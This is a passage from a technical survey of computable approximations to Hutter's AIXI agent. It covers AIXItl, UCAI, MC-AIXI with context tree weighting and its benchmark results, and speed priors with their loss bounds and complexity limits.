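Nobody can compute this value, but a program can establish lower bounds on it. Suppose $p$ follows a fixed plan and finds a 20-bit environment program that fits the history and in which the plan earns a total reward of 5. This environment alone adds $5 \times 2^{-20}$ to the value of the plan. Other environments can only add more, because AIXItl requires rewards that are never negative. So $p$ can safely output $5 \times 2^{-20}$, and with more time it can find more environments and raise the estimate. (Hutter leaves out the normalization of the probabilities, which would scale all estimates equally.)

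The whole algorithm is as follows.

1. List all binary strings of length $l_P$ and check whether each one is a proof that some program never overestimates its own value. Keep the programs with such a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Attach a timer to each remaining program. If it produces no output within $t$ steps in some cycle, its estimate for that cycle becomes 0 and its action is arbitrary.
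4. In each cycle, run all the programs on the actual history. They keep their working memory from earlier cycles.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

### The size of the constants

Running up to $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle. The horizon does not appear in this figure because each program does its own planning within its $t$ steps. A one-time proof search also checks $2^{l_P}$ strings, taking on the order of $l_P^2$ steps for each.

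For $l = 100$, which is enough bits for about 12 characters of text, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ candidates. With a time limit of a billion steps, one cycle takes about $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

The proof search takes far more steps. A proof about a program has to describe the program, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. Even for $l_P = 1{,}000$, or 125 characters, the search takes about $10^{307}$ steps. Hutter acknowledges that this one-time search limits the practical meaning of the bound per cycle. In theory, the search could also do work in advance that no candidate could do in time. For example, if the agent has to decrypt messages that depend on the factors of a known number, the search could find a program that already contains the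 factors. Hutter adds that no practical amount of setup time would be enough for this.

For a fixed $l$, however, $2^l$ is a constant, so if the time limit grows polynomially with the length of the history, AIXItl's time per cycle does too. In this formal sense, AIXItl stays in the complexity class of the policies it chooses from. This does not conflict with the PSPACE-hardness of planning, because in a hard environment all the short, fast policies may do badly, and then AIXItl does too.

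### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares AIXItl with every program $p$ that meets three conditions: $p$ is at most $l$ bits long, it takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that it never overestimates its own value. In every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of $p$. Hutter calls an agent with this property "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. The result follows immediately because AIXItl always adopts the highest estimate.

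But the theorem compares estimates, and a higher estimate doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose two cycles remain. Program A would earn 0 in the first cycle and 1 in the second, and its estimate in the first cycle is 1. In the second cycle it still picks the right action but has no time to justify it, so it outputs an estimate of 0. Program B outputs a correct estimate of 0.2 in the second cycle. AIXItl follows A in the first cycle, switches to B in the second and collects 0.2, whereas A would have collected 1. AIXItl's estimate was still at least as high as A's in both cycles, as the theorem requires.

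Larger limits reduce this problem, because the candidates then include versions of A that make better estimates. Hutter expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense" as the limits grow. But Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI is not limit computable, so no sequence of programs like this can converge to AIXI's exact action after every history. Hutter also notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program began, but he expects this to cause little trouble when the task consists of separate episodes.

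The proof requirement also excludes some good policies. A program may find excellent actions quickly but need far longer to justify them with a high estimate. Other programs never overestimate their value, but the shortest proof of this is too long or no proof exists. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated policy could find good actions without some kind of justification, but concedes that this justification may not translate into an estimate of expected reward.

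This concession matters because the estimate depends on what the program itself will do later. A program that uses nearly all its $t$ steps in every cycle has no time to simulate even one later cycle of its own behavior, so it needs a mathematical shortcut, which a proof can sometimes supply. For example, a short program may compute the digits of $\pi$ slowly and a longer one quickly. A proof that the two agree lets an agent reason about an environment that contains the slow program without running that program.

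The designer must also choose the limits $t$ and $l$ without guidance from the theory. A program is not penalized for using all $t$ steps, but it gets an estimate of 0 if it needs one more. AIXItl itself uses $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle to match programs that use only $t$. Its own code is short, since apart from a fixed part it only has to record $l$, $t$ and $l_P$, but it runs far too long to be one of its own candidates. Another policy with $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle might do much better. Hutter would have preferred an agent that takes at most $t$ steps and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit, but he says that such an agent may not exist.

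### Katayama's variants without fixed limits

A computable agent does not need limits on time and length. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, returned to a mixture over environments and wrote the environments in a language whose programs always terminate, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such a language cannot express every computable environment, but it can express any Turing machine with a timeout, however long. Katayama calls the agent Unlimited Computable AI, or UCAI.

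Without a length limit, the mixture is an infinite sum, but the agent can still approximate it because the programs' weights have a finite sum. If the unexamined programs have a combined weight of 0.001, and the total reward lies between 0 and 10, they can change an action's value by at most 0.01. Katayama proves that a program can compute each action's value to any precision. This is stronger than limit computability because the digits the program has produced never change later.

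Choosing the best action is harder, because comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama solves this by randomizing the least significant digits of the prior weights, which lets the agent compute its choice exactly with probability 1.

None of this limits the running time. A terminating program can run for an extremely long time, separating two close values may require a very large number of programs, and the planning still branches at every step. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey, concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computation time as AIXItl. Both the survey and Katayama describe AIXItl as an agent with bounded environment programs. This description fits Hutter's first design better than the policy search he named AIXItl, so Katayama's claim of greater power is about the class of environments.

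### MC-AIXI and context tree weighting

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) gave up the generality of AIXItl to get an agent that could run in practice. Like AIXI, MC-AIXI has an explicit model made of a mixture of models, but its mixture contains only models that predict each bit of a percept from a limited number of recent bits. It plans by sampling possible futures from this mixture.

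Each model is a prediction suffix tree. It reads the history backward until it reaches a leaf, and the leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. In one small example, this probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, it is 0.3 when the bit before was 1, and 0.5 when the bit before was 0. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in the same context, it estimates the probability of another one as

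$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

The agent does not know the right tree either, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. A tree whose shape takes $c$ bits to describe has a prior weight of $2^{-c}$, so simpler trees get more weight, much as shorter programs do in AIXI. The tree in the example takes 5 bits if $D = 3$, so its weight is 1/32. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. For $D = 32$, which MC-AIXI uses in its simplest tests, the number of trees has about 760 million digits.

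Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes this average exactly without listing the trees. It keeps one full tree and stores in each node $n$ the counts of the bits that followed that context. From the counts it computes $P_{\text{count}}(n)$, the probability that the counting rule assigns to those bits. It then combines the nodes from the bottom up:

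$$P(n) = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n) + \tfrac12\,P(n0)\,P(n1).$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that branch on the next bit back, to the nodes $n0$ and $n1$. Each factor in the product is a sum over many subtrees, so multiplying them accounts for every pair of subtrees at once. At the maximum depth there is no second term, and the probability is computed from the counts alone.

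With $D = 1$ there are two trees, one that uses no context and one that uses the last bit as context. Suppose the history starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree without context assigns these four bits a probability of 3/128. Both ones follow a 0 and both zeros follow a 1, so the other tree assigns the four bits a probability of $3/8 \times 3/8 = 9/64$, which is six times as much. The odds are now 6 to 1 in its favor, and the mixture gives a probability of about 0.79 that the next bit is 1.

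A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so each update takes on the order of $D$ steps, while listing the trees would take on the order of $2^{2^D}$. To adapt the method to an agent, Veness and colleagues add the actions to the context without predicting them and use a separate tree for each bit of the percept. A percept of $B$ bits then takes about $B \times D$ node updates, regardless of how long the agent has been running.

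This predictor is efficiently evaluable in the strictest sense, and a program can sample from it one bit at a time. If the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited stretch of recent history, and the depth $D$ covers that stretch, the total squared error of the predictions grows only logarithmically with time. But the required depth can be large. In a version of the video game Pacman, each cycle takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 covers fewer than four past cycles. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or audio.

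### Searching with the learned model

To choose an action, MC-AIXI repeatedly simulates the future from the current history and builds a search tree as it goes. At a history $h$ in this tree, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{H(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward of earlier simulations that took this action, the rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $T$ counts the visits. The first term favors actions that have done well so far, the second favors actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between them. The search always tries untried actions first.

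The predictor then draws a percept. When the simulation reaches a new part of the tree, it adds a node and plays random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. During the simulation, the program updates the context trees as if the events had really happened, so the search accounts for what the agent would learn from them. Afterward, the program reverses these updates.

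The cost of one action is therefore about

$$S \times H \times B \times D$$

node updates, for $S$ simulations, a horizon of $H$ steps, percepts of $B$ bits and trees of depth $D$. Reversing the updates takes about as long again. In a problem called Tiger, these numbers are 25,000, 5, 9 and 96, which gives 108 million updates. Veness and colleagues report 10.6 seconds per action for it. In Pacman, 500 simulations over 4 steps take about 4.6 million updates, whereas a full expectimax tree would have $2^{104}$, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$, possible futures.

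MC-AIXI thus takes only $S \times H$ times as long as its predictor, and the designer chooses both $S$ and $H$. It stays in the predictor's complexity class because it is not required to guarantee a near-optimal action in that time. Its value estimates converge to the expectimax values as the number of simulations grows, but the number needed may be exponential in the horizon, as in the binary tree with a single rewarding leaf.

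### The test problems of 2011

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on eight small problems and on the Pacman game. After the agent had explored each environment to learn a model, they measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and follows it with random actions.

| Problem | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward with tree search | With the simpler planner |
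|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
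| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With these resources, MC-AIXI came close to the optimum on all eight problems. It also matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where Veness and colleagues could compare them. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against the chosen opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The opponent in tic-tac-toe moved at random.

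The Tiger problem shows why an agent may need to plan to gather information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After one listen, opening a door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two listens that agree, the probability of choosing correctly rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7, so the agent should listen at least twice. In the extended version, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner fails here because it estimates the value of each action as if all later actions were random.

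On most of the other problems, the two planners did about equally well. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest set of problems, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore better evidence for the predictor than for the search.

Pacman was much larger, with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent did not know the maze and received only 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food and ghosts. Over 250,000 cycles it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. More experience and more simulations both improved its score.

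To get these results, Veness and colleagues had to make the agent take random actions, which are not part of AIXI's theory. AIXI explores whenever the expected benefit over its lifetime is high enough, but a planner that looks only four steps ahead misses most of that benefit. The agent acted randomly less often over time. In Pacman, nearly all its actions were random at first, and about 37% still were after 100,000 cycles. Veness and colleagues argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum in environments where no mistake is permanent, though they say the argument isn't completely rigorous.

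### Later approximations

One way to improve MC-AIXI is to give its predictor a better summary of the past. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the recent bits with answers to yes/no questions about the whole history. For an agent that manages an epidemic, one question might be whether infections have risen for three days in a row. Context tree weighting works as before, except that each level of the tree corresponds to a question. Veness and colleagues had suggested this extension in 2011.

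A large set of questions would make the trees too deep, so the agent first selects the useful ones. It looks for combinations of answers and actions that make a particular reward much more likely, and drops questions that don't help identify those combinations. It repeats this on random subsets and keeps the questions selected most often. The planner is the same tree search as in MC-AIXI. The predictor's running time also depends on the questions, which can involve logical inference and may take much longer to answer than reading a bit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues applied the agent to epidemic control on large contact networks and called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. Twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, they still regarded a good practical approximation as an open problem.

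A neural network can replace the explicit mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues ran programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict the output. A network that minimizes its prediction error on such data has to approximate a Bayesian mixture over the programs that generated the data. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each later prediction only requires running the network. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can help networks learn universal prediction strategies. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust these learned predictors are.

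These networks can't have the optimality guarantees of the universal mixture. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of them. Training is also limited to programs that produce their output in a reasonable time, so the network learns the patterns that fast programs can generate. The network only predicts, so an agent that uses it still needs a way to choose actions.

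Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter and Legg, assessed this line of work in *From AGI to ASI*. They find that practical, scalable algorithms remain elusive, and that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence. They also say that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. But they argue that training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale.

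In AIXI's design, such a predictor would still need explicit planning, although two later agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, have the predictor do most of the planning. Genewein and colleagues point out that worst-case limits such as PSPACE-hardness also apply to advanced AI systems, but that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case requires. They leave open how closely the planning software around current models matches AIXI's ideal, and to what extent models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning learn to make decisions without that software.

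## 2002 to 2016: speed priors, or universal prediction of efficient environments

MC-AIXI's predictor is fast, but it can only learn patterns in recent bits. A more general predictor would learn every environment that runs in polynomial time, though it would not need to learn any others. Speed priors are an attempt to build one. Like Solomonoff's mixture, they combine all programs, but they give a program less weight the longer it runs. This makes them computable, and they need few observations to learn. But they can't be computed in polynomial time, and the same argument shows that no polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time environment.

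Most of this theory is about passive prediction. The predictor receives a sequence of bits $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ one at a time and gives a probability for the next bit. Its predictions do not affect the sequence.

### Running all programs at once

Solomonoff's mixture ignores running time, so a 50-bit program that prints its first bit after $2^{1000}$ steps gets the same weight as one that prints immediately. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the mixture therefore assigns high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. He assumed that the process behind the data has limited resources. If so, the total probability of all data that take more than $t$ steps to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$.

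Schmidhuber defined such a prior using an algorithm that runs all programs in phases, which his earlier report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), calls FAST. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of length $|p| \le i$ from the beginning for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, each one-bit program gets 512 steps and each ten-bit program gets one. The programs of each length together get $2^i$ steps, so phase $i$ takes $i \cdot 2^i$ steps. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the same division of time in an anytime algorithm for the universal mixture.

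Schmidhuber's speed prior gives phase $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$ and each program a weight of $2^{-|p|}$ within the phase:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum covers the programs whose output in phase $i$ begins with $x$.

A sampler can produce essentially the same distribution by tossing coins. It tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes $i$ tosses, it allows $2^i$ steps of computation. It then runs a program whose bits are also coin tosses, halving the remaining time whenever the program reads another bit. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares this to a monkey at a keyboard that has to type a time limit before the program. Fewer than one run in a thousand gets more than 1,024 steps, but the average running time is infinite, because each possible time limit is twice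 as long as the previous one and half as likely.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote this prior in a form that is easier to analyze. Let $t(p,x)$ be the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. FAST first gets that far in about phase $|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)$. The weight of that phase is about $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$, and the program's own weight adds another factor of $2^{-|p|}$. Later phases only double the total, so up to a constant factor

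$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The length counts twice because a longer program both starts printing in a later phase and gets less weight in every phase. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which it counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The name comes from Leonid Levin's complexity measure $Kt$, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time. The two priors can disagree about which of two programs deserves more weight:

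| Program | Weight in Solomonoff's mixture | Weight in $S_{Kt}$ | Weight in $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, $2^{10}$ steps | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-50}$ |
| 10 bits, $2^{25}$ steps | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-35}$ | $2^{-45}$ |

$S_{Kt}$ favors the longer, faster program by 32 to 1, and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ favors the shorter, slower one by the same ratio.

Both priors eventually give slow programs much less weight than fast ones. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of the sequence in $n^2$ steps. In $S_{Kt}$, all programs that need at least $n^3$ steps then have a combined weight of at most $2^{20}/n$ times the weight of this program. The bound falls below 1% after about 100 million bits.

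### The loss bound for $S_{Kt}$

Filan and colleagues call a data source $\mu$ estimable in polynomial time if a polynomial-time program computes the probability of every finite sequence up to a constant factor. The definition covers all deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, and random sources such as a biased coin.

At each step, the predictor chooses a prediction and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong bit and 0 for a correct one. It chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss according to $S_{Kt}$. Let $L_n$ be its expected total loss over $n$ steps, and let $L_n^\mu$ be the loss of a predictor that knows $\mu$. Filan and colleagues proved that

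$$L_n - L_n^{\mu} \;\le\; 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,D_n}, \qquad \text{with } D_n = O(\log n).$$

Since $L_n^\mu$ is at most $n$, the extra loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the extra loss per step goes to zero. If $D_n$ is 100 after a million steps and the informed predictor has made 100,000 errors, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most about 6,500 more. On a deterministic sequence, the informed predictor makes no errors and the bound is $2D_n$, which grows only logarithmically.

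$D_n$ is the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x)/S_{Kt}(x))$, where $x$ is the first $n$ bits. The formula containing $D_n$ holds for any prior, so the proof only has to show that $S_{Kt}(x)$ is never much smaller than $\mu(x)$. It does this by finding one short, fast program for each $x$.

The program is a decoder. It assigns each possible sequence $x$ a subinterval of the numbers from 0 to 1, with width equal to the probability of $x$. For a coin that produces 0 with probability 3/4, sequences that start with 0 have the subinterval $[0, 3/4)$, and those that start with 00 have $[0, 9/16)$. The decoder reads its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and prints each bit as soon as the digits read so far determine which subinterval contains the number. If the first digit is 0, the number is below 1/2 and therefore in $[0, 9/16)$, so the decoder can print 00 after reading one digit.

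An input of about $\log_2(1/\mu(x))$ digits, plus a constant, is always enough to make the decoder print $x$. To do so, the decoder only has to compute about $2n$ probabilities, which takes polynomial time. A universal computer can simulate the decoder with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. So $S_{Kt}$ contains a program for $x$ with weight

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\mu(x)}{\text{a polynomial in } n \text{ and } \log(1/\mu(x))}$$

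for some constant $c$. In the expected logarithm, $\mu(x)$ cancels out and the polynomial leaves a term of order $\log n$. For Solomonoff's mixture, which has no penalty for time, $D_n$ stays below a constant, so the penalty adds only the logarithm.

Filan and colleagues emphasize that all the hidden constants depend on the environment. For a deterministic sequence with a 1,000-bit program that takes $n^3$ steps, $D_n$ is at most $1000 \ln 2 + 3 \ln n$. After a million bits this is about 735, which allows about 1,470 errors. If the program took $n^{100}$ steps, the bound would be about 4,150 errors. Slow environments therefore reduce predictive accuracy only slightly, but they greatly increase the time needed to compute the predictions.

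No bound can hold uniformly for all polynomial-time sequences. Any $n$ bits are the start of some such sequence, because a program can contain them and then print zeros forever. A predictor that has seen fewer than $n$ bits can't do well on all of these sequences.

### Why the proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior

In $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the same decoder has the weight $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, so the proof gives only

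$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\mu(x)^2}{\text{a polynomial in } n \text{ and } \log(1/\mu(x))}.$$

For a deterministic sequence, $\mu(x)$ is 1, so squaring it changes nothing. Filan and colleagues could therefore prove that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also makes only logarithmically many errors on every deterministic sequence that a program prints in polynomial time.

For a random source, the square adds the entropy of the first $n$ bits to the bound on $D_n$. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, so the bound grows in proportion to $n$. A bound on the extra loss that grows this fast is uninformative, since the loss can't exceed 1 per step.

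This does not prove that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts random sequences badly. A prior can assign far too little probability to whole sequences and still give the right ratio between the probabilities of the two possible next bits. But if the weights behave like squared probabilities, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ would give odds of about 9 to 1 on heads, instead of 3 to 1, for a coin that lands heads three times as often as tails. Heads would still be the better guess, but the wrong odds could lead to bad bets. Filan and colleagues suspected that the loss bound for random sources is false for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but left the question open.

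### How long the priors take to compute

A program can approximate $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ by running the first $k$ phases of FAST and adding up the contributions it finds. The later phases add at most $2^{-k}$ in total, so the program can stop when $2^{-k}$ is less than, say, 1% of the sum so far.

How soon this happens depends on $x$. If the $n$ bits of $x$ have no pattern, every program for $x$ must contain roughly all of them, and $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ can be as small as about $2^{-2n}$. The computation then needs about $2n$ phases, or about $4^n$ steps up to a polynomial factor, which is about $10^{18}$ for 30 bits. So $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is computable in exponential time.

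The same method takes much longer for $S_{Kt}$, because very long programs can still contribute a lot. There are $2^{k+1}$ programs of length $k+1$. Each must take at least $k+1$ steps, since it has to read its own bits. If they all took just that long and printed $x$, they would add

$$2^{k+1} \times \frac{2^{-(k+1)}}{k+1} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

The uncertainty after $k$ phases thus falls only like $1/k$ instead of $2^{-k}$. For a patternless $x$, the program needs about $2^n$ phases, so it takes on the order of $2^{2^n}$ steps. For 10 bits, this is more than $10^{308}$ steps. The best upper bound that Filan and colleagues proved is doubly exponential time.

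Both priors are easier to compute on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. If a program of $l$ bits prints the first $n$ bits in $f(n)$ steps, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ of those bits is at least about $2^{-2l}/f(n)$. The number of phases then grows only with $\log f(n)$, so FAST finishes in polynomial time.

Prediction, however, also requires computing the probability of the continuation that does not occur. Filan and colleagues do this with a program that prints the first $n$ bits of the sequence and then the wrong bit. Specifying $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ extra bits. Since length counts twice in $S_{\text{Fast}}$, this reduces the weight by a factor of about $n^4$, and the running time remains polynomial. For $S_{Kt}$, the number of phases grows in proportion to $f(n)$ itself, so the method takes exponential time even on these sequences.

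| Prior | Computing time on any sequence | Computing time on a polynomial-time sequence |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | exponential | polynomial |
| $S_{Kt}$ | doubly exponential | exponential |

The polynomial time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ includes a factor of about $2^{2l}$. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about $10^{60}$, so the result has no direct practical use. It also applies only to deterministic sequences. If the environment tosses a fair coin at every step, no short program prints the resulting sequence, and the method takes exponential time again.

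### The diagonal argument

Filan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute either of these priors, even approximately, in polynomial time on every sequence. Their argument derives a contradiction from the prior's success at prediction, and a slightly simplified version works for both priors.

Suppose a polynomial-time program computes $S$, which stands for either prior, to within 10%. A second program can use it to construct a sequence. At each step, the second program computes the approximate probabilities of the two possible next bits and prints the less likely one, or 1 if they are equal.

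This takes two evaluations of the approximation per bit, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time. By the lower bounds above, $S$ must give the sequence's first $n$ bits a probability of at least a constant divided by a polynomial in $n$. But each bit is the one with the lower approximate probability, so even with the 10% error, its true conditional probability under $S$ is at most 0.55. The first $n$ bits therefore have probability at most $0.55^n$, which eventually falls below any constant divided by a polynomial. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

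Suppose, for example, that the program that prints this sequence is 1,000 bits long and takes $n^3$ steps. Then $S_{Kt}$ must give the first 2,000 bits a probability of at least about $10^{-311}$, but by construction the probability is below $10^{-519}$.

The argument works because the class of polynomial-time sequences contains the sequence built by inverting any polynomial-time predictor's predictions. Each such predictor fails on its own inverted sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on the whole class must take more than polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to any other class that contains these inverted sequences. Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on all computable sequences and is incomputable, which is consistent with the argument by Putnam that Sterkenburg discusses.

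Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, shows the same pattern for primitive recursive predictors, a class between the polynomial-time predictors and all computable ones. These predictors are programs whose loops all have a limit fixed before the loop starts, so they always halt, though they may take an astronomically long time. Leshem constructs a computable predictor whose average loss on every sequence is eventually almost as low as that of any primitive recursive predictor, and proves that no predictor with this property is itself primitive recursive. No computable predictor can match every computable predictor in this way. For any computable predictor, Leshem builds a computable sequence on which that predictor has an expected loss of at least 1/3 at every step, while another computable predictor makes no errors.

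Each of these artificial sequences is designed to defeat one particular predictor. A polynomial-time predictor could still do well on most sequences that occur in practice. However, if one-way functions exist, pseudorandom sequences from cryptography would defeat every polynomial-time predictor at once.

### Fixing the polynomial in advance

The diagonal argument does not rule out a polynomial-time predictor for a class of sources with a fixed time limit, such as $n^2$ steps. The predictor may take longer than $n^2$ steps and still run in polynomial time. The sequence that defeats the predictor then also takes longer than $n^2$ steps to compute, so it may fall outside the class.

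Vovk (1989), in *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences*, had studied such predictors long before the speed priors. Suppose the designer fixes a polynomial time limit and a logarithmic limit on how many of its own bits a program may read. Then, as Filan and colleagues describe Vovk's result, a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source whose probabilities a program can compute within both limits. With a limit of $c \log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n^c$ possible program beginnings, so trying all of them takes polynomial time.

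The limit of logarithmically many bits grows with the length of the sequence, so a source that needs a 1,000-bit program eventually enters the class, although with $c = 10$ this happens only at about $n = 2^{100}$. Filan and colleagues object that the choice of limits is arbitrary and that the predictor can fail on sources that need a higher polynomial time limit. $S_{Kt}$ requires no such choice, but it takes doubly exponential time, so a designer with a fixed amount of computing time may prefer a predictor with an upper limit on running time. Leshem notes that his construction also works with explicit time limits, but that its guarantee then covers only predictors within those limits.

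Researchers are still looking for efficient ways to use time-bounded mixtures. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) considers the distribution produced by running a universal computer for $t$ steps on random input. Earlier methods could sample likely continuations of a given sequence, but their running time was exponential in the sequence's computational depth, which is roughly how many bits shorter its description can be if it is allowed a very long time to run. The newer method also gives the computer the earlier part of the sequence as input. For most sequences and most positions in them, the method can then sample approximately from the resulting distribution in time polynomial in $t$. However, the paper stresses that this extra input does not by itself guarantee correct extrapolation.

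### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied program length instead of running time. He asked how long a predictor's program has to be if the predictor may use unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no errors after some point. Legg proved that a computable predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most $n$ bits can generate must itself have a program of at least about $n$ bits.

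The proof again inverts the predictions. A fixed piece of code can run any predictor and print the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor has 500 bits and the extra code has 100, together they form a 600-bit program for a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. So a predictor that learns all sequences with programs up to 10,000 bits must have a program of at least 9,900 bits.

Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this length exist. Such a predictor stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print infinite sequences. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then predicts using the first one whose output matches the data. Storing the number takes about $n$ bits, and without it the predictor would have no way to determine when to stop waiting for the other programs.

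Efficient sequences don't require such a long predictor. If a program prints the $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps, a short predictor can learn the sequence by trying all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. Each prediction then takes on the order of $4^n$ steps. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. A predictor that learns all sequences up to some limit on program length and time per bit must therefore exceed at least one of these limits, approximately. The speed priors have very short definitions, so they must exceed the time limit.

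Legg's theorem also implies that in any consistent formal system, there is a limit on $n$ beyond which no proof can show that a particular predictor learns all sequences with programs of at most $n$ bits. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor, and that program would be a short description of the predictor, which the theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. He concludes that research on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The limit does not affect the guarantees for the speed priors, which cover only efficient sequences.

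### Planning with a speed prior

Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) proposes an agent called AIS, which is AIXI with the speed prior in place of the universal mixture. According to Schmidhuber, the predictions of AIS converge to the true probabilities in every environment that the speed prior dominates, meaning that the prior always assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of the true probability. His later essay, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, presents the speed prior as a way to scale the universal approach down to something computable.

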